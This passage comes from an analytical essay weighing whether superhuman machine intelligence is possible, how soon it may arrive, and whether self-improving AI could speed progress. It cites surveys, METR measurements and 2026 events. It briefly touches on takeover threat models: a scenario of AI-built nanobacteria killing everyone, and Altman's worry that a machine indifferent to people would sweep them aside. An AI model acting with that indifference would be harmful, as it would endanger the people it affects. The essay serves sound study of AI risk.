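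Pinker held to his position in November, and Robbins awarded him a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir". Pinker also listed six things that would all have to happen before AI could kill everyone. In NetEase's condensed Chinese translation, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), the first is an AI that could invent, on its own, rocket-propelled nanobacteria that spread on the jet stream and kill at a set time. Pinker took this weapon from a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. This is too strict a condition for SMI, because a machine could outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual work and still be unable to build such a weapon, which may not be possible at all.

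### One quantity or many

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is not one quantity. They take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Scoring it with a single number would require dividing all possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. Many ways of doing so are about equally reasonable, and they give very different results. They also point out that people treat the human pattern of strengths as the standard, although people read slowly and can't hold much in working memory. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and liable to make errors that few people would make.

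The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in an essay that The New Atlantis praised, concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

SMI as defined here requires many separate comparisons between machines and people, but no common scale of intelligence. Suppose Ann plays chess better than Ben, and Ben translates better than Ann. Which of them is more able overall depends on how much weight each skill gets. But if Carla beats them both at both skills, she is more able whatever the weights. SMI resembles Carla's case, since it is a machine that beats the best people at nearly everything.

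The word "nearly" brings back some of the difficulty. To say that a machine beats people at nearly all intellectual work, someone has to list the kinds of work, and one list might count as a single item what another divides into fifty. A machine could also beat people at 95% of the list but fail at the one skill that everything else depends on. There may be no exact day when SMI arrives, and experts may disagree for years about whether it has. Many useful concepts are vague in this way, and no argument for paying attention to SMI needs a precise date.

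Alexander's evidence from correlations supports less than he suggests. Each generation of GPT has had more computing power and better training than the one before, so we should expect its abilities to improve together. This pattern is a good reason to think the next model will be better than the last at most things, but it doesn't show that people and machines can be measured on the same scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of IQ tests, on which language models already score above the human average. A high score may go with other abilities in people, but it may not in a machine that learned differently, so we can't infer from the score that the machine is good at anything else.

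A strange intelligence may matter to the case for attention even if it never qualifies as SMI. Suppose a machine was far better than any person at breaking into computers and designing viruses, but bad at running a restaurant. It would not be SMI, because there would be too much intellectual work at which it was not superhuman, but it could still be extremely dangerous. If intelligence is many different abilities, some of the danger could come before SMI, and tests of average ability could miss it.

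### Pinker's predictions

Alexander also attacked Pinker's record. In 2022 the two men discussed errors that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had found in GPT-2 and GPT-3. For example, the models could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and argued that enormous amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker said he doubted AI would improve exponentially. By the time of the exchange, Alexander pointed out, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

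These forecasts are a reason to discount Pinker's view of what larger models will fail at, but they are weaker evidence against his account of intelligence. He had also said in 2022 that even if larger models avoided the old blunders, this would not show that they were approaching artificial general intelligence. But if no success would count as evidence that machines are becoming generally more capable, his account cannot be tested. To make it testable, Pinker would have to name some kinds of intellectual work that machines will still do worse than people, and say why.

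### Learning without experiments

Pinker's point about observation is stronger. Thought alone can't reveal how a new drug affects the liver, and a trial that follows patients for two years takes two years no matter who designs it. This counts heavily against stories in which a machine designs a new kind of weapon that works without any testing.

This limit does not mean that people will stay ahead of machines, because it applies to people too. A machine could beat the best human scientists by choosing more informative experiments, running more of them at once, or noticing what thousands of published results imply together.

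A machine can get better at some subjects with almost no new observations of the world. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the board game Go, and within three days of playing against itself it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a proof without such observations.

The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean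 community certified it as correct the next day.

The proof partly supports each man. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes programs and essays, so it is a poor example of Pinker's mechanism that is good at some problems and not others. A chess computer fits that description much better. But in mathematics a machine can test its ideas with little effort and without error, so Pinker's limit on knowledge matters least there. People also contributed to the proof. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

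People still lead in other work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, and people led the rest. Much of that work is choosing which questions to pursue and judging unclear results, which no program can check the way Lean checks a proof. It is too early to say whether people will keep this lead. Machines may improve more slowly where feedback is slow and ambiguous, or they may improve there too, a little later.

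### Ceilings

Nobody has given a good reason why machine ability should stop at the human level. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy in food, and neither limit applies to a data centre. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from Yudkowsky's institute, argues from the history of automation that once computers can do a task at all, they generally come to do it far better and faster than people. In Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

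A game of Go has a clear winner, however, and a program can practise on unlimited games. A model that learns from human writing might level off near the ability of the people who wrote it, because it has no better examples to imitate. Developers try to get past this limit by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The results in mathematics show that a model trained this way can surpass the people it learned from, at least where answers can be checked.

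Alexander's argument also has a gap. If nobody knows where progress will level off, it could level off far above us, only slightly above us, or below us in some important respect. Not knowing the limit isn't evidence that it is high. But it is enough for the first premise of the case for attention, because a critic who rejects that premise has to show that the limit is low.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gives a more practical reason for doubt. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes of superintelligent machines, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He does not know whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks they would require many key innovations, and that making today's language models larger will not be nearly enough.

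Newport is right that nobody has a design for superhuman machine intelligence. But AI developers have rarely had a design for the abilities their systems gained. They trained general models, and the abilities came out of the training. His argument would be much stronger if he identified one of the missing innovations and explained why nobody is likely to find it soon.

He anticipates the reply that the models themselves will make the missing discoveries. He calls this a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. That idea is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and its age is no argument against it. But Good left out an important factor, how much each improvement helps with the next one.

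### Self-improvement as a feedback loop

Chalmers filled the gap with a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. That is hard to test if nobody can measure intelligence. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a quantity that researchers can measure, the efficiency of software. Call it *A*. If better algorithms let an AI system do the same work with half as many operations, *A* has doubled. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that *c* is the fixed amount of computing power they run on. The research effort *E* is then

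*E* = *c* × *A*.

When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast. The additional research raises *A* further, which creates a feedback loop.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the doubling before it. Since the researchers now work twice as fast, the time it takes changes by a factor of

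2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

If *r* is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before, while if *r* is less than 1, each takes longer. In the table, the first doubling takes a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
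| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With *r* at 2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. No real process can do this, so *r* would have to fall as software approached the best that is possible, but software could improve a great deal before then. With *r* at 0.5, self-improvement still happens but slows down over time.

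The evidence so far doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates give substantial probability to values above 1, but they are very uncertain, and the value could also be below 1. The inputs are also hard to measure. Counting research papers, for example, misses ideas that an AI company borrows from universities or another field. The post recommends that researchers run experiments to measure the returns instead of arguing over old data.

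Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, and a co-author argue in *rebooting the singularity* that fast growth is possible. One of their figures comes from linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation of resources. A reader pointed out an error in their range for *r*, and the corrected 90% interval is 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values at which growth would fizzle and values at which it would be explosive.

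Another reader doubted that copies of an AI system are worth as much as extra researchers, because a thousand copies may share the same blind spots, while each new human colleague brings different training and ideas. The co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer. Copies of her could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker engineers.

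A fairly small penalty of this kind can change the outcome. Suppose *r* is 1.2, so that each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last. Growth speeds up if doubling the researchers doubles their output, but slows down if it multiplies their output by only 1.74.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it very unlikely that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes how fast and for how long their intelligence would then grow.

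Thorstad first argues that claims of extremely fast growth need very good evidence, because fast growth usually levels off. In Bostrom's model, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to the growth of the time, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population this year is a little over 8 billion.

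Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more. He adds that machines can't escape the problem by being better researchers, because the difficulty comes from the subject they study.

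This is a good objection to Chalmers, who supported his thesis mainly by comparing an average person with Turing, who helped invent the computer. As Thorstad says, one example from the earliest days of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about later discoveries. But the objection does not refute the feedback loop, because the value of *r* already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, yet progress stayed exponential for decades because the effort behind it grew. Self-improving AI would be a new way to increase that effort, though Thorstad's evidence leaves open whether the effort would grow fast enough.

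The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. AI research needs experiments that occupy chips for weeks, and new chips need factories, mines and power stations. The formula *E* = *c* × *A* leaves this out, because it treats more thinking as a full substitute for more computing power. Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

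Thorstad's last objection is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has grown at best linearly. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. The result depends partly on the units, at least for games. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Without a natural unit of intelligence, nobody can say which description is correct, and the same problem affects claims that intelligence itself will grow exponentially. Thorstad's doubts overlap with Pinker's here, and they are a good reason to be wary of claims about machines a thousand times more intelligent than people.

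SMI does not require anything like that. Thorstad's target is close to Chalmers's AI++, a much higher bar than SMI. SMI only has to outperform the best people, and ordinary, gradual progress could achieve that, with *r* well below 1 and human researchers doing most of the work. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, similarly distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety.

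### Evidence from 2026

In 2026 people could begin to check whether AI was speeding up its own development. In September Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than any gain in speed. By Thorstad's arithmetic, even if Claude's 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would become large only if the share kept rising, and at 90% the work would go ten times as fast.

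Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. The lack of a significant speed-up is what one would expect if writing code had not been the main bottleneck.

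In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The situation may have changed since the measurements behind the October report, or he may have been using the term loosely to mean any help that AI gives its developers. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements and because a company that sells AI has little to gain from reporting that AI has not sped up its work.

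On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. According to standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add data and computing power, progress should have slowed.

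Something other than the usual growth in scale therefore seems to have helped. It may have been AI doing research, but it could also have been better data or a few good ideas from human researchers, and the loss curve alone is not enough to tell which. The figures also cover only one company and less than a year. If *r* is above 1 and AI is now doing much of the research, improvement should keep getting faster even when a company adds no computing power. If human researchers made a few important discoveries in 2026, improvement should slow again as the gains from those discoveries run out.

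## How far off it is, and whether distance is a reason to wait

Many people who accept that SMI is possible see no reason to think about it yet, because they expect it to be a long way off. Their objection depends on both a forecast that SMI is distant and a principle that distant problems can wait. The principle doesn't apply if SMI may arrive in 2030, and even a reliable forecast of 2080 wouldn't show that SMI can wait if some distant problems need early work.

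### Mars and the AAAI fellows

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the objection its best-known form in 2015. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said a Mars colony might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, but working on that today isn't productive. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, but said he didn't know.

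Ng thought that human-level AI needed very different algorithms because machines learn less efficiently than people. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was right about the inefficiency, but machines became good translators anyway, so it was a poor predictor of how long good performance would take.

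Oren Etzioni, who had called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex", went looking for data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long records of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied:

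| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey contained no question about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They added that Etzioni could equally well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and argued that by his reasoning people should also ignore climate change.

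The answer options also hid the most important information. A fellow who thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving by 2041 would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 2500. The fellows were right about the first ten years. That period ended in March 2026 without a machine that fitted Bostrom's definition, which includes general wisdom and social skills.

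In 2020 Etzioni made a more useful proposal in MIT Technology Review, which was to watch for early signs of superintelligence. He called these signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. His examples were programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He expected people to still have ample time to prepare after such a sign appeared.

By late 2026 all three signs had partly appeared. Driverless taxis carried passengers in several American cities, but only within limited areas. AI models answered medical questions for huge numbers of people, but humans still did most of the examining and treating of patients. Models set up and ran machine-learning experiments, but humans still chose most of the questions. AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, although proving major theorems was not on the list of signs. Because the signs appeared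 gradually and other abilities advanced faster, nobody could have used them to pick the day when preparation should begin, though watching for signs is still sensible.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A better survey asks for probabilities instead of a single answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Who replied probably affected these dates. Delegates to a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, were about twice as likely to reply as invitees overall, and they tended to give earlier dates.

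The research group AI Impacts has since run the longest series of such surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the combined forecasts from the first three rounds:

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every job |
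|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The column for tasks gives the date of "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The column for jobs gives the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. High-level machine intelligence is a stricter standard than SMI in some ways, since it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

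The two dates ought to be close together, because a job consists of tasks, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about jobs, people had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led people to give later dates.

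Another change in wording doubled the forecast time to high-level machine intelligence, from 17 years to 34. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Their answers gave even odds by 2040. The other half received fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Their answers gave even odds by 2057. Most people have no settled probability for an event like this, so they construct an answer on the spot, using the numbers in the question as a starting point.

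Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Both steps involve judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by a given year at 98%, 45% and 7%, the average is 50%, even though two of the three think it will probably take longer. So a 50% chance by 2047 does not mean that half of all researchers expected it by then.

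A common criticism of the survey is that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 answered. Grace replies in *FAQ*, a defence of the method, that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the organisers paid participants to get a broader sample. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave earlier dates than others, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Grace still describes the answers as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts.

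Researchers' forecasts are too rough to support a claim that SMI will arrive in 2047. They are better evidence of how uncertain researchers are. The combined forecast that gave a 50% chance by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

### Forecasts made in 2026

More recent forecasts generally put the date earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, found that prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

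The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and other specialists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the April and May 2026 survey, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

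The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' figures for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

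This definition sets a lower bar for ability than SMI does, because it uses the 90th percentile rather than the best people. It is more demanding in other respects, because even an AI company's system that outperformed everyone at everything would not count until the company sold it at a reasonable price and most of the panel agreed that it qualified.

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, a standard close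 to SMI, would arrive before 2028.

They had become much more confident in less than three months. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

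Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate behind the largest change in the forecast. The estimate also concerns only one company, and its range of 1.3 to 3 covers everything from a modest gain to an extraordinary one. The report is a reason to give more weight to an arrival in the next few years, but the forecast could easily move back, since it moved this far mainly because of one report.

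### Time horizons

METR also produced the measurement that forecasters cite most often. Its staff give AI models many tasks, mostly in software, and measure each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it. They then fit a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed, so a model with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

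*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it would take a little over six doublings. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach that length in the autumn of 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would do so in mid-2030. Even an error that large in the doubling time changes the date by only about two years, so a sceptic has to argue that the trend will stop or that it measures the wrong thing.

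There is some evidence that METR's time horizon measures the wrong thing. The estimates depend on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a revised set of tasks in January 2026 raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The revision also reduced the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which performance dropped substantially when researchers judged each result as a whole.

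Models also did worse when a task required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has answers a computer can check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The measure is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 times the length for real work at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google.

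A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, real work would be only a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If it doubled only once a year, the same gap would take five years to close. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate, particularly if staff give models harder work as the models improve. But anyone who predicts SMI from METR's trend needs to explain why the growth would carry over to ordinary work, where goals are unclear and mistakes may take months to show.

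### The forecasting record

People have predicted human-level machines too early since the field of AI began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

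Premature predictions have continued. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks eleven prominent forecasts, had settled five by September 2026, and four had missed: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, AI agents would join the workforce, and AI would be smarter than any human. Eleven forecasts chosen for their prominence are a small and biased sample, but *AI 2027* also predicted progress too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%.

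Other recent forecasts were much too slow. In 2025 LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An American institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous mathematical problems. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the panel put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026 and a second, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

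One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. The optimists score (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, and the pessimists score (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25. One event is not enough to show who forecasts better in general. The date may also have surprised the optimists, since someone who gave 81% by 2040 could still have expected success in the 2030s.

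Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives more examples. More than 1,000 researchers answered the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose results came out in September 2026. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this importance was about 2054. Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but even he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

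Some forecasts went out of date within weeks. The LEAP survey in spring 2026 asked for forecasts of the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) recounts how a METR researcher's forecasts for the year, made on 14 January, already seemed much too conservative a month later.

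People have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests with clear answers, and overestimated how soon it would replace workers. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. SMI falls between doing well on such tests and replacing workers. It requires only ability, so it could arrive well before it changed the economy. But that ability must extend to nearly all intellectual work, including slow work and work without clear answers, which tests mostly leave out.

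Neither kind of error is a reason to think that SMI is certainly far away. Six decades of premature predictions show that confident dates deserve little trust, including late ones. Dafoe and Russell give the example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The case is unusual, and many dismissals of proposed technologies were correct, but it shows that an expert's confidence may be very weak evidence when one new idea could change the answer. Given the whole record, forecasters should spread their probability over many decades, including the next one.

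### Whether a distant problem can wait

A problem's distance is not always a reason to wait. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of astronomers detecting a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069. Governments would start work on stopping it at once rather than wait until 2068, partly because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

The asteroid example refutes the general principle, but astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path and show that it would hit, and nobody can make a comparable calculation for SMI. A sceptic can therefore agree that people should respond to a known asteroid while denying that SMI is a known threat of that kind.

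Russell also compared SMI to the arrival of aliens, in a 2014 article with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In their example, a superior civilisation sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply that the aliens should call when they get here. This is closer to SMI, because nobody would know what the visitors wanted or could do. But the message still makes their arrival close to certain. In a fairer version, experts would disagree about whether the message was genuine, some putting the chance at one in five and others calling it a hoax. Most people would probably still want somebody to study the message, though they might object to rebuilding the economy around it.

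Ng's comparison with Mars reflects the uncertainty better, since nobody knows whether people will ever settle there in large numbers. But a planet fills up slowly, so colonists would see overpopulation coming for generations and could deal with it as it grew. If self-improvement makes AI progress faster, there might be much less warning of SMI. Russell also objected that companies are already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

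Waiting is sometimes right, because people who start later may know more and have better tools, and early work on a poorly understood problem can be useless. Ng made this kind of objection when he said he didn't know how to work productively on evil AI, and it could hold even if SMI were close. How long preparation takes and when it does the most good are separate questions from how far away SMI is. Distance alone is a reason to wait only for someone who is confident that SMI is far away.

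A worked example shows how much confidence that takes. Imagine a reader who thinks Ng was probably right in 2015 and gives 60% to the view that SMI is centuries away. She gives 30% to a middle view that puts the chance of SMI by 2040 at 15%, a little below what the LEAP experts' answers imply for AGI by 2039. She gives only 10% to the view that it is very close, with a 90% chance by 2040. Her overall probability is the sum of the last column:

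| View | Chance of SMI by 2040 on this view | Her confidence in the view | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries away | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Middle | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Very close | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Total | | 100% | 13.5% |

She would tell a pollster that SMI is probably centuries away, yet she should give it about a one in seven chance of arriving by 2040. If she dismissed the view that SMI is very close and moved its 10% to the centuries view, the chance would still be 4.5%. To get the original chance below 1% without changing the balance between the other two views, she would need to be more than 97% sure that SMI is centuries away. Nothing in the surveys or the forecasting record justifies that much confidence, and Ng himself said he didn't know.

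A 13.5% chance by 2040 may be a good reason to pay for research, but it is a much weaker reason for an expensive emergency measure. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow the development of their most advanced systems, and they call this urgent because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their conclusion depends on that early date, unlike the case for attention. If 2027 passes without such a system, people may take the next warning less seriously, but the reader who is 60% confident in Ng's view would still have a reason to want someone working on the problem.

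## Whether it would be dangerous

A machine could outperform people at nearly all intellectual work and still do them no harm. Altman expected danger mainly from indifference. In his first post of 2015, he pointed out that people who wash their hands don't wish the bacteria ill, but just don't want them to get in the way. He thought SMI might treat humanity the same way, because most goals could make use of resources that people use now.

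The example does not explain why anyone would build a machine that cares so little about people, or why its makers could not simply change it. Answering those questions takes a longer argument about goals, and most of the serious objections are to particular steps in that argument.

### The argument from misaligned goals

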